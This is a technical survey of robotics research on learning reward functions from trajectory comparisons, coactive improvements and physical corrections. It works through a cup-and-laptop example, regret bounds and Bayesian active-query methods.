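# Robotics research on learning reward functions from trajectory comparisons and corrections

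## Why roboticists turned from demonstrations to comparisons and corrections

In reward learning, a machine works out a rule for scoring its own behaviour from what a person does. Older methods start from demonstrations, which are complete examples of a task that a person performs or guides. From about 2012, several groups of roboticists built methods that require less of the person, who picks the better of two motions, slightly improves a proposed motion, or pushes the robot's arm while it moves. The robot then adjusts its scoring rule to fit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied comparisons to large neural networks, training simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between short video clips. The feedback training that developers now use on language models grew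 partly out of that work.

### How a robot scores a path

A trajectory is the path a robot follows over time, represented as a sequence of positions or of states and actions. Motion planners, the programs that compute trajectories, mostly look for a path that the arm can physically follow without hitting anything. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, pointed out that such a path can still be bad. A checkout robot can swing a kitchen knife close past a customer without touching anybody, or carry a heavy item straight over a carton of eggs instead of around it. A glass of water should stay upright, move smoothly and keep away from electronics, but a planner that checks only for collisions doesn't account for these preferences. Preferences can also conflict. In one of the paper's scenes, both available ways of moving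 a flower vase were poor, since one contorted the arm and the other tilted the vase.

A programmer can easily write some of these preferences into the planner by hand, such as keeping a vase upright. Jain and colleagues found others difficult to specify, such as not moving heavy objects over fragile ones. They also argued that nobody can anticipate every preference without knowing where the robot will work and for whom, so they wanted the robot to learn preferences from its user.

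What the robot learns is a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, higher being better. Some robotics papers call it a score or an objective, or, with the sign reversed, a cost. Nearly all the robotics work described here uses a very simple form. The designer chooses some features, meaning measured properties of a trajectory such as its height above the table. Each feature has a reward weight, a number that says how much the feature counts and in which direction. The reward is the sum of the products:

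reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) scales every feature to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the weights comparable. The number of features varies widely between studies. Jain and colleagues at Cornell computed 75 from the motion of the arm and the object, and added others for pairs of object properties, such as a heavy object above a fragile one. Because the weights on these added features apply to properties rather than particular objects, what a robot learns about a metal box and a glass table can also apply to a tin and a carton of eggs.

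In a simple example, a robot has to carry a cup across a desk with a laptop on it. The task is simplified from one given to participants in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017). The robot can take path A, over the laptop, or path B, around it. The two features are height and closeness to the laptop. The numbers are invented for illustration.

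| Path | Height | Closeness to laptop | Reward under the robot's starting weights (−1, 0) | Reward under the user's true weights (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, over the laptop | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| B, round the laptop | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

A negative weight means that less of the feature is better. The robot starts with a small negative weight on height and zero weight on laptops, so it picks A, which is slightly lower. The user also mildly dislikes height but cares twice as much about the laptop, and so prefers B by a wide margin. The robot's sensors can't detect the user's laptop weight of −2, so the robot has to infer it from something the user does.

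### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

The established way to do this was inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well under it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the inverse problem of finding the reward function that a given optimal behaviour optimises. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) treated an expert as someone who maximises a weighted sum of known features, and gave driving as a case where the trade-offs are hard to write down but an expert can show them. In the usual formulation for linear rewards, restated in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the learner looks for weights under which the best behaviour has the same average feature totals as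 the expert's.

Roboticists have a robot infer a reward rather than copy a recorded motion because the reward still applies when the furniture is rearranged. Losey and colleagues give the example of a person who corrects a robot to move closer to one table. A robot that has learned a reward from this correction will move closer to a second table as well.

In inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. This defect is well known, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it as basic to the problem. Suppose the user demonstrates path B, and A is the only alternative. The true weights (−1, −2) explain the choice. So do (−10, −20), which are the true weights multiplied by ten, and (−1, −0.2), which describe a user who hardly minds the laptop. Even weights of zero fit, because they make all paths equally good. Among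 other problems, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list sensitivity to prior knowledge and computation that grows steeply with the size of the problem.

Comparisons and corrections still leave the ambiguity. If the user only says they prefer B to A, exactly the same weights remain possible. Roboticists turned to this weaker feedback because people struggle to produce demonstrations.

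### The trouble with seven joints

The two robots in the Cornell experiments, Baxter and the PR2, each have two arms with seven joints. Six numbers specify a gripper's position and orientation, so the seventh joint lets the elbow move while the gripper stays still. Someone demonstrating a motion therefore has to specify more than the gripper's path. Jain and colleagues wrote that the user must give the arm's full configuration at each time step, in a way that is consistent in space and time, which they called "extremely challenging".

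The difficulty matters because the learning methods assume that demonstrations are good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that margin methods fit a reward under which the demonstration scores higher than every alternative by a fixed margin. If the user controlled the elbow clumsily, the method will try to learn a reward that favours clumsy elbow movements. Other methods tolerate noise but still assume that the demonstration was at least close to the best.

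To support their claim about how hard it is to demonstrate motions to a robot, Jain and colleagues cite *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (2012), by Baris Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, but its findings are milder than their wording suggests. The researchers asked 34 students with no background in robotics or machine learning to teach a humanoid robot by guiding its seven-joint arm by hand, a technique called kinesthetic teaching. When the robot recorded the whole motion, 46% of the participants fully succeeded in teaching a task with a definite goal, such as pushing a block through a hole or closing the lid of a box. The students also taught gestures, such as a salute. Two animation experts judged the gestures taught by continuous guiding to be further from perfect than those built from a few separate poses, which the researchers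 attributed partly to the difficulty of moving such an arm smoothly.

In another condition, 22 of the students received a ready-made skill that narrowly failed, for instance by missing its target by a few centimetres, and edited its poses to make it work. Of these students, 64% fully succeeded, the highest rate in the study. Twelve found it easier to start from the rough skill than from their own demonstration, five found it harder, and five saw no difference. These results give some support to asking users for weaker feedback, such as improvements to a proposal, but the evidence is weak. The editing condition always came last, so the students had had practice, and they edited separate poses, whereas the first figure comes from continuous motions. The students also rated continuous demonstration favourably, even though they did not reliably do it well.

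Newer studies have had similar results. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compared three ways of demonstrating with 12 university students, who needed less practice to guide an arm by hand than to steer it remotely, yet preferred remote control for collecting data on a large scale. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach three tasks by hand guidance, joystick and hand gestures. All eight chose hand guidance as the easiest. The robot successfully replayed their hand-guided demonstrations 88% of the time for picking up a peg, but only 58% of the time for wrapping a cable round a fixture, and the other two methods did worse on the cable. One cause the paper discusses is the old problem of the spare joint, which lets a user steer the arm into a posture that completes the current movement but is awkward for the next one. Both samples are small.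 The studies show that demonstration remains difficult for some tasks, but neither tested comparisons or corrections, so they cannot show that those alternatives are better.

Researchers outside the Cornell group also complained about demonstrations. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) write that people find it hard to demonstrate aggressive driving manoeuvres or robot arm motions, and to say how much numerical reward a motion deserves. Christiano and colleagues say it is also hard to demonstrate behaviour for robots with many joints and non-human bodies. They wanted a method for tasks in which a person can recognise the right behaviour but not produce it.

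### Three weaker kinds of feedback

In a footnote, Jain and colleagues explain their alternative by analogy with a search engine. It is hard for a user to name the best web page for a query but easy to click on a result that looks better than the one above it, and the click still gives information about the ranking. The analogy has some history, since co-author Thorsten Joachims had also co-written the 2012 paper on coactive learning that the robot method adapts.

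In coactive learning, the system proposes an answer and the user returns a somewhat better one, not necessarily the best. On the robots, the user could look through a ranked list of simulated trajectories and click on the first that was better than the top one. The user could also correct a single point of the path. On Baxter, whose arm goes weightless when someone holds its wrist, the user moved the point by hand, and on the PR2 the user dragged it on a screen. In the cup example, the user would only need to move the middle of path A away from the laptop, even if the new path still crossed a corner of the keyboard. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2015) distinguish experts, who can demonstrate the optimal trajectory, from non-experts, who can only provide a better one than the robot's.

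A comparison requires even less from the person. The robot shows two trajectories, or parts of trajectories, and the person says which is better. Sadigh and colleagues study active queries, in which the robot chooses a pair because it predicts that the answer will be informative.

In a physical correction, a person pushes, pulls or repositions the robot, and the robot uses this as evidence about the reward function. Robots had long been able to yield safely to a push. But conventional controllers treat it as a disturbance, so when the person lets go, the arm returns to its old path and the person has to push again. Bajcsy and colleagues observed that people usually push for a reason. If the user shoves the arm sideways as the cup nears the laptop, the robot's reward weights are probably wrong, and it should change them in time to do the rest of the task differently. Coactive learning, by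 contrast, is meant to improve the robot's next proposal.

Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, but they provide less information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, accept that good demonstrations are hard to get, but call learning from comparisons very inefficient because the robot has to learn a continuous function of many dimensions from two-way answers. In the cup example, a competent demonstration of path B implies that B is at least as good as every other path the arm could take, while choosing B over A implies only that B is better than A. Much of the mathematics of active queries is meant to get more information from each answer.

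The main papers appeared within a few years of one another.

| Date | Work | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Jain and colleagues, with Baxter at a grocery checkout | Improves a proposed trajectory |
| 2015 | Jain and colleagues, journal version, which adds household chores on the PR2 | Improves a proposed trajectory |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Chooses between two clips of one to two seconds |
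| July 2017 | Sadigh and colleagues | Chooses between two trajectories that the robot selected |
| November 2017 | Bajcsy and colleagues | Pushes the arm during the task |

The June date comes from two announcements: DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), published on the 12th, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), published on the 13th. The table is in date order, which does not mean that each entry built on the one before it. Learning from trajectory comparisons also predates the table. Jain's group and the 2017 paper both cite a 2012 method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli that used them. There are other substitutes for demonstration besides comparisons and corrections. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Sources of human feedback*, list spoken language, the use of an off-switch and the state in which a person has left a room.

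### What could settle the claims

The several claims made for weaker feedback need different kinds of evidence. Mathematical analysis can show that a robot's choices must approach the best ones as feedback accumulates, if people behave as the proof assumes, for example by making corrections that are improvements on average. Experiments in which the researcher sets the correct reward in advance can test whether a method finds it and how quickly. The user in these experiments is often simulated by a program, which doesn't get tired or confused as a person might.

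Testing whether the feedback is easy to give requires human participants, but researchers can't look up the true weights of a person's reward function. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore chose the objective themselves and showed participants the desired path beforehand. This made the results measurable, but it meant the study tested whether people could convey an assigned preference rather than their own. All ten participants had technical backgrounds.

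None of this is evidence of why the researchers did the work. A common account is that the roboticists were pursuing usability, while the 2017 paper was a response to worries about advanced AI. The papers' stated aims, citations and funding can support or weaken that account, but they are firmer evidence of what the researchers wrote than of what motivated them.

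## Theory of coactive learning: improving a proposed trajectory a little at a time

Coactive learning came out of work on search engines. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) describes a system that receives a query, presents a ranked list of pages and records the user's clicks. If the list is A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, a list that starts with B and D would probably have served the user better. That list is still unlikely to be the best possible one, because the user may never have seen the best pages. The system therefore has an improved answer to learn from, but no numerical scores and no best possible answer.

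They checked whether clicks point to improvements by reanalysing a study in which 16 undergraduates answered ten questions with Google. Moving the clicked results to the top improved the list for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%, according to rankings by five human assessors. For most of the remaining queries, the list didn't change because the student had clicked only the first result or nothing. Clicks were still informative for students who received Google's top ten results in reverse order.

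Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, compare coactive learning with two older models. In a bandit problem, the learner tries one option and receives a numerical reward. In a duelling bandit problem, the learner picks two options and finds out which is better, much as a robot does when it asks for a comparison. In coactive learning, the learner picks one option and the user supplies the other. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, see this as the main theoretical advantage of coactive learning, because the user leads the learner towards good options that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

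### The Trajectory Preference Perceptron

The 2012 paper suggested personal robotics as an application, and Joachims pursued it with Jain, Saxena and others at Cornell. In their version, a description of the task and the surrounding objects replaces the query, and a trajectory replaces the list of pages. They named their algorithm the Trajectory Preference Perceptron, for the perceptron, an old classification method that adjusts its weights after each mistake.

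The main practical difference is in finding the best answer. A search engine can score every page and sort them, but an arm with seven joints has infinitely many paths. Jain and colleagues therefore work with a sample, and each round of learning has four steps:

1. A planner generates a set of collision-free trajectories by growing a tree of random movements from the starting position. Many of these would be near-copies of each other, so the researchers add imaginary obstacles that block the paths already found.
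2. The robot computes the features of each trajectory and ranks the set by the current reward weights.
3. The user accepts the top trajectory or returns a better one.
4. The robot updates its weights by the difference in features:

new weights = old weights + (features of the user's trajectory − features of the robot's trajectory)

If the user accepts the proposal, the difference is zero and the weights stay as they are.

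In the cup example, the robot starts with weights of −1 on height and 0 on closeness to the laptop, and proposes path A, which passes over the laptop. The user returns path B, which goes around it. B's height value is 0.1 higher than A's and its closeness value is 0.7 lower, so the weights change from (−1, 0) to (−0.9, −0.7). The robot now scores A at −0.74 and B at −0.34, so it picks B.

The user doesn't have to find B. Suppose they only nudge the middle of path A sideways, producing a path C that still crosses a corner of the keyboard. C has a height of 0.25 and a closeness of 0.5, and the update gives weights of (−0.95, −0.3).

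| Path | Starting weights (−1, 0) | After the user returns B (−0.9, −0.7) | After the user returns C (−0.95, −0.3) | User's true weights (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, over the laptop | −0.20 | −0.74 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| B, round the laptop | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| C, over a corner | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.39 | −1.25 |

Even after the weaker correction, the robot next chooses B, a path the user never showed it. The user indicated a direction of improvement, and the planner found a path that goes further in that direction.

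### Three interfaces, one kind of data

All three ways of giving feedback pair the robot's proposed trajectory with a better one. In re-ranking, the user clicks a trajectory in the ranked list, and that trajectory is the improvement. In the other two methods, the user changes a waypoint, one of the points that define the path, by moving Baxter's weightless arm or dragging a point on the PR2's screen. If the robot plans to pass through points 1, 2 and 4, and the user moves point 2 to point 3, the improved trajectory runs through 1, 3 and 4. The robot computes features for the new path the same way whichever interface the user chose.

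The interfaces suit different situations. If the robot has ranked a set of bad trajectories in the right order, the user has nothing better to click on, and learning by re-ranking stops. The user can still improve a trajectory by moving a waypoint, which also helps to fix a small fault in an otherwise good path. Participants in the Cornell user study relied more on moving the arm when tasks were difficult. Users saw each proposal in a simulator before the robot carried it out, since an untrained robot's first attempts could be far from what the user wanted.

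### What the features measure

The reward has two parts, one of which concerns the objects that the carried item passes. At each waypoint, the robot considers every object within a set distance of the item or directly below it. For each object, it records the distance to a collision along each of three axes and whether the object lies underneath.

The weights on these numbers depend on the properties of both objects. Jain and colleagues use heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic as examples. Six properties make 36 ordered pairs, and with four numbers for each pair, the robot has 144 weights to learn. A laptop counts as both fragile and electronic. When a user moves a cup of water away from one, the update changes the weights for liquid near fragile things and for liquid near electronic things by the same amount, because a single correction does not indicate which property mattered.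 The robot will then also steer water away from a glass table, which the user may or may not want. Later corrections near other objects can separate the effects of the two properties.

The other part of the reward uses the 75 features of the motion itself. Of these, 27 describe the arm's posture, including the highest and lowest positions of the wrist and elbow in each third of the trajectory. Another 28 describe how far the object tilts and how much it shakes. The last 20 describe the object's distance from nearby surfaces, from the table and from the goal. Dividing the motion into thirds lets the robot learn, for example, that a cup should stay upright while the robot carries it but may tilt at the end, when the robot pours.

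### How much better the feedback has to be

The mathematical guarantee needs a measure of how good the user's improvements are. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback α-informative if, in every round,

improvement the user makes ≥ α × (largest possible improvement) − ξ

where both improvements are differences in the user's true reward, measured from the robot's proposal. The number α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the possible improvement that the user delivers. In the cup example, going from A to B would gain 1.3, and going from A to C gains 0.55, which makes α about 0.42. The slack ξ (xi) is the amount by which the feedback falls short of this share in a given round.

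If α is 1 and there is no slack, the user always returns the best trajectory. Jain and colleagues therefore describe maximum margin planning, a method of learning from demonstrations, as the special case in which α is 1. They require their own users to meet the condition only on average over the choices a person might make, which allows occasional mistakes.

The condition requires more than a slightly better path each time. If the proposals stay bad and the user makes smaller and smaller adjustments, no fixed α will satisfy it. The algorithm can run without a value for α. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021), which uses the same condition for other kinds of feedback, notes that nobody can calculate α in practice.

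### The regret bound

Regret is the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the one the robot proposed, averaged over all rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved the following bound, and Jain and colleagues adapted the proof to their robots:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_T) / (αT)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the cup example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Number of rounds | |
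| α | Share of the possible improvement that the user delivers | 0.42, if the user's corrections are all as good as path C |
| R | Greatest possible length of a list of features (the square root of the sum of their squares) | √2, since there are two features between 0 and 1 |
| ‖w\*‖ | Length of the user's true weights, calculated in the same way | √5 |
| ξ₁ to ξ_T | Slack in each round | 0 |

Without slack, the second term is zero and the bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

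The proof uses two facts about the learned weights, which start at zero and can be pictured as an arrow that each update extends.

The weight vector grows slowly. Each update has a length of at most 2R. The robot proposed the trajectory that scores highest under its current weights, so the user's trajectory can't score higher, and the update never points even partly in the direction of those weights. The squared length of the weight vector therefore rises by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds the vector's length is at most 2R√T. In the cup example, the update for path B has a squared length of 0.5, but the squared length of the weight vector rises only from 1 to 1.3.

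Each improvement also moves the arrow towards the user's true weights. If we multiply each learned weight by the matching true weight and add up the results, the total rises in each round by exactly the improvement the user made. Path B, for instance, adds 1.3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this total can't exceed the product of the two arrows' lengths, so all the user's improvements together come to at most 2R√T × ‖w\*‖.

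The feedback condition implies that the regret in any round is at most the sum of the user's improvement and the slack, divided by α. Adding this up over the rounds and dividing by T gives the bound. Less formally, the average improvement has to shrink over the rounds, and if the user always makes a fixed share of the possible improvement, the improvements can only become small when the robot's proposals are close to the best.

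For the cup example, the bound is about 15/√T. Rewards lie between 0 and −3, so regret can't exceed 3, and the bound only drops below that after 25 rounds. After 100 rounds it is 1.5, still more than the difference between paths A and B. Reaching 0.1 would take about 22,000 rounds. With 75 features between 0 and 1, R could be as large as 8.7, which would weaken the bound further. Participants in the Cornell study gave feedback about five times per task. The theorem shows that the method improves over a long run, but the evidence that it learns quickly has to come from experiments.

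The bound is also on average regret, which can be low even if the robot sometimes proposes a terrible trajectory when it meets an unfamiliar arrangement of objects. Such a trajectory could be dangerous if the robot is carrying a knife.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Jain and colleagues point out that some combination of α and slack will describe any feedback, so the bound is useful only if the slack is small on average. If a user's feedback falls short by 0.1 on average and α is 0.42, the bound's second term stays at about 0.24 however long training continues. Random errors can cancel, because slack is negative when the user does better than required, but a consistent bias doesn't. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) showed that coactive algorithms can become unstable and ineffective when feedback is noisy and biased, and proposed perturbing what the system shows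 users as a remedy.

The bound also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested their algorithm on web-search data that no linear rule could fit perfectly, and the algorithm's regret levelled off above zero. A user who likes the cup at a medium height would cause the same problem, since a single weight on height can only favour high paths or low ones.

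Even if the reward is linear, the designer may have left out a feature that matters. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) simulated this in route-planning problems by giving the expert a feature that the learner couldn't observe, so no set of weights could remove the need for corrections. With a robot, someone might move the cup because it blocks their view of the television. If the cup's height and closeness to the laptop also change, the update will change the weights on those features, even though they weren't the reason for the correction. Jain and colleagues also assumed that the robot had a complete description of its surroundings, including the properties of every object.

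The planner can also cause problems, because the proof requires that the user's trajectory not score higher than the robot's under the current weights. Re-ranking meets this requirement, since the user chooses from a list the robot has already ranked. But a user who moves a waypoint can create a path that the planner never sampled, and the robot may score it above its own proposal. In that case, the problem may be the search rather than the weights. Goetschalckx and colleagues handle this by examining the whole sequence of the expert's edits and learning from the last version that the current weights still rank below the original.

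### Low regret without the right weights

When comparing their work with earlier methods, Jain and colleagues write that their score function "theoretically converges to user's hidden function". Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it bounds the regret of the robot's choices without determining the weights of the score function.

In the cup example, the robot's weights are (−0.9, −0.7) after the user returns path B. The robot then proposes B every time, the user accepts, and the weights never change. Regret is zero from then on, even though the learned weights make the laptop slightly less important than height, while the user cares about the laptop twice as much as height.

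The error in the weights can lead to a wrong choice when the furniture moves. Suppose the robot must now choose between a low route (height 0.2, closeness 0.45) and a high one (height 0.5, closeness 0.2). It scores the low route at −0.50 and the high one at −0.59, so it picks the low route. The user prefers the high route, which scores −0.9 under the true weights, against −1.1 for the low one. If the user corrects the robot, its weights become (−0.6, −0.95), which is closer to the true ratio. The robot therefore improves its weights only where they lead it to a wrong choice. This is enough for a robot that keeps working with the same person, but it makes the weights unreliable for inferring what the person values or for leaving the robot to work alone somewhere new.

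A learner cannot fully recover the true weights from a user's choices. As Sakaue (2026) explains in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, the choices carry information about the direction of the weights but none about their overall size.

### Later extensions

Several papers have since relaxed the original assumptions. Goetschalckx and colleagues drop the requirement that the planner finds the best trajectory, and assume that both the planner and the expert can only improve a solution locally. They bound the expert's effort, measured by the number of edits, rather than the regret. Effort may be the more natural measure for someone training a robot. With the ordinary update, the bound on the average number of edits per problem after T problems falls in proportion to 1/√T. If the learner multiplies each update by the number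 of edits, the bound falls in proportion to 1/T, so the expert's total effort stays below a fixed limit however many problems arrive.

Schmittle and colleagues extend the analysis to any feedback that a designer can translate into a penalty on the robot's possible actions, such as a choice between two actions or an instruction to avoid doors. In their framework, the coactive update is one step of gradient descent, the standard method of reducing an error by making small changes to the weights. But their general argument gives a bound for coactive learning that doesn't shrink with time, so they return to the original proof to recover the 1/√T rate.

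*POLAR* (2022), a toolkit for learning robot users' preferences, treats a suggested improvement as a comparison that the user may have got wrong. It combines suggestions and ordinary comparisons in one probabilistic model, and its developers recommend assuming more noise in the suggestions.

Tucker and colleagues remove the assumption of a linear reward. They show that any method of learning from pairs can replace the perceptron, and that its accumulated error on those pairs then determines the regret. For a linear perceptron, this gives the original bound. They also apply this to language models, where the user's edited draft is the improved version. However, they don't expect to find a comparable formula for the error of a large neural network.

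The fastest recent progress has been on a closely related problem, online inverse linear optimisation, in which the user returns the best available option instead of a slightly better one. Results for this problem usually concern total regret, not the average per round. A 1/√T rate for the average corresponds to a total that grows with √T. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier method that tracks the region of weights still consistent with the user's choices and bases its next recommendation on the centre of that region. Every substantial mistake cuts the region's volume by a constant factor, and the total regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

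Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, went further and proved that total regret need not grow with time. For d features it stays below a constant times √d, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. This is consistent with Shivaswamy and Joachims's proof that no coactive algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general, even with perfect feedback. Their proof uses a problem in which every round involves a new feature, so nothing the learner finds out helps it later, whereas a robot with a fixed list of features can reuse what it learns.

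These results also qualify the first Cornell paper's claim that its regret bound shrinks at the same rate as if the user had supplied optimal demonstrations. The comparison was fair for the demonstration methods of 2013, but with a fixed number of features, optimal feedback now allows average regret to fall in proportion to 1/T.

Sakaue leaves open whether the √d result extends to users who only slightly improve the trajectory, but reports that a 2026 method by Cai and colleagues works with any feedback at least as good as the recommendation. That method bounds regret relative to what the user returned, and dividing the bound by α, as in the last step of the original proof, gives a bound on regret relative to the best option. Sakaue's own logarithmic method also allows imperfect choices, with a bound that grows with the square root of the user's total shortfall from the best options. *Minimax-Optimal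 Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) gives a finer bound of the same type.

The √d algorithm is far from usable on a robot. Its constant is about two million, which Sakaue did not try to reduce, and the known bound on its computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. Cai and colleagues' method guarantees a total regret proportional to d when feedback is optimal, and each round needs only one search for the best option and a modest amount of arithmetic.

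## Theory of active queries: choosing which two trajectories to compare

Unlike a coactive learner, a robot that asks for a comparison has to supply both trajectories itself, and it learns very little from the answer. Zhou and Bıyık (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that each answer carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a self-driving car has five reward weights, each with ten possible values, for a total of 100,000 combinations. One bit can at best halve the remaining combinations, so the car needs at least 17 answers to find the right one, even if the user never makes a mistake. It needs far more if it chooses its questions badly, and it learns nothing from a question whose answer it can already predict.

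Methods for choosing questions need a belief, meaning the probability of each candidate reward function given the answers so far, and a rule that uses this belief to score possible questions.

### Three earlier methods

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) maintained a probability distribution over policies, the rules by which a machine picks its actions, instead of learning a reward function. Their expert sees two short trajectories, most of them ten steps long, that start from the same state and says which one looks more like the target behaviour. For each candidate policy, the method calculates how far each trajectory lies from what that policy would have done. It assumes that the expert's answer is more reliable when the difference between the two distances is larger.

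Wilson and colleagues proposed two ways to pick the pair. Query by disagreement draws a starting state at random, draws two policies from the belief and runs both. If the trajectories differ enough, the expert compares them. Otherwise, the method tries another starting state. The second rule generates many candidate pairs, estimates how much each possible answer would change the belief, and selects the pair with the largest expected change. This rule is more selective but takes more computation.

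*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by robot swarms, where an expert can recognise good group behaviour but can't say what each robot should do. The robot shows one new behaviour at a time, and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. Features don't have to be designed by hand, because the method clusters the robot's sensor and motor readings and describes a behaviour by the share of time it spends in each cluster. It then considers all the weights that fit the expert's answers, and scores a new behaviour by the expected reward of whichever is better, the new behaviour or the best so far.

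In the cup example, suppose path A is the best so far and the weights (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) are equally likely. If the robot shows path B and the user answers correctly, the robot gets a reward of −0.2 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, or −0.35 on average. It could get −0.4 on average by choosing B without asking. The answer therefore raises the average reward by only 0.05, although it would settle which weights are right. Judging questions by reward in this way suits Akrour and colleagues, who wanted competent behaviour and treated an accurate reward function as a means to it. The exact score took too much computation in their setting, so they used an approximation without the original's guarantees.

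Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, objected that a ranking gives only one bit of information. They asked the expert for numerical ratings instead, citing a review of psychological experiments in which people could convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varied in one dimension. Because people rate inconsistently, the robot fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a reward for each attempt and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The robot practises a task such as grasping, using the predicted rewards to improve. After each round, it picks the most promising attempt so far. It asks for a rating only if the expert hasn't already rated that attempt and the prediction is uncertain enough, compared with the noise in the ratings.

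### A belief over reward weights

Sadigh and colleagues returned to comparisons and used them to learn the weights of a linear reward. Their main example is a car sharing a road with another car. Its five features measure how close it is to the road's edges, how well it keeps to its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from the other car. Since only the relative sizes of the weights affect which trajectory is best, they limited the weight vector to a length of at most 1. The possible weight vectors therefore fill a five-dimensional ball, and at first every point in it is equally likely.

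The user may make mistakes, especially when two trajectories are about equally good. Sadigh and colleagues represent this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring an option rises smoothly with its advantage in reward:

chance of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of B − reward of A))

After each answer, the robot multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a user with those weights would give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. The table shows this for the cup example when the user chooses path B, ignoring the limit on length.

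| | Weights (−1, 0) | Weights (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward of B minus reward of A | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| Chance that this user chooses B | 0.475 | 0.786 |
| Probability × chance | 0.238 | 0.393 |
| Probability after the answer | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The probability of the second set of weights rises only to 0.62 because a user who doesn't mind the laptop would still choose B almost half the time. Reaching 0.95 would take about six such answers in a row. If the user had chosen A, the probability would have fallen to 0.29.

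In this model, larger weights also mean that the user chooses more consistently. Multiplying (−1, −2) by ten raises the chance of choosing B from 79% to almost 100%.

With five continuous weights, the robot can't list every candidate, so it works with a random sample from the belief. The Metropolis algorithm produces the sample by taking a random walk through the ball that spends more time where the belief is higher. To make this faster, Sadigh and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry chance with a simpler function:

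min(1, e^(reward of the chosen trajectory − reward of the other))

Candidates that agree with the answer keep their full probability before rescaling, and the more strongly a candidate disagrees, the more it loses. Both functions are log-concave, which rules out separate peaks, and products of log-concave functions are also log-concave. The belief therefore keeps a single peak however many answers arrive, and efficient methods exist for sampling from such a belief. The simpler function also gives the random walk a known starting point. However, it does not favor candidates that agree strongly with an answer over those that agree weakly. In the cup example, it would raise the probability of (−1, −2) only to about 0.52.

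### Choosing the question that removes the most volume

Each question cuts the ball in two. Candidates on one side of the cut prefer trajectory A and those on the other side prefer B, so an answer reduces the probabilities on the losing side. The total probability before rescaling is the belief's volume, and volume removal means choosing the question whose answer is expected to reduce it most. Since the robot doesn't know which answer it will get, it scores a question by the less helpful one:

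score = the smaller of [average of (1 − chance of choosing A)] and [average of (1 − chance of choosing B)]

Each average is over the sampled candidates. For paths A and B in the cup example, the averages are 0.63 and 0.37, so the score is the smaller value, 0.37. The highest possible score is 0.5, when both answers are equally likely under the robot's belief.

Most earlier methods searched a fixed or sampled set of possible questions. Sadigh and colleagues expected this to work badly for continuous motions because even a large set covers few of the possibilities. Their method instead builds each question by choosing the cars' starting positions, the other car's actions and two sequences of controls for the user's car. Both trajectories share the same starting positions and the same actions by the other car, so they differ only in how the user's car is driven. An optimiser repeatedly makes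 small changes to these choices to raise the score.

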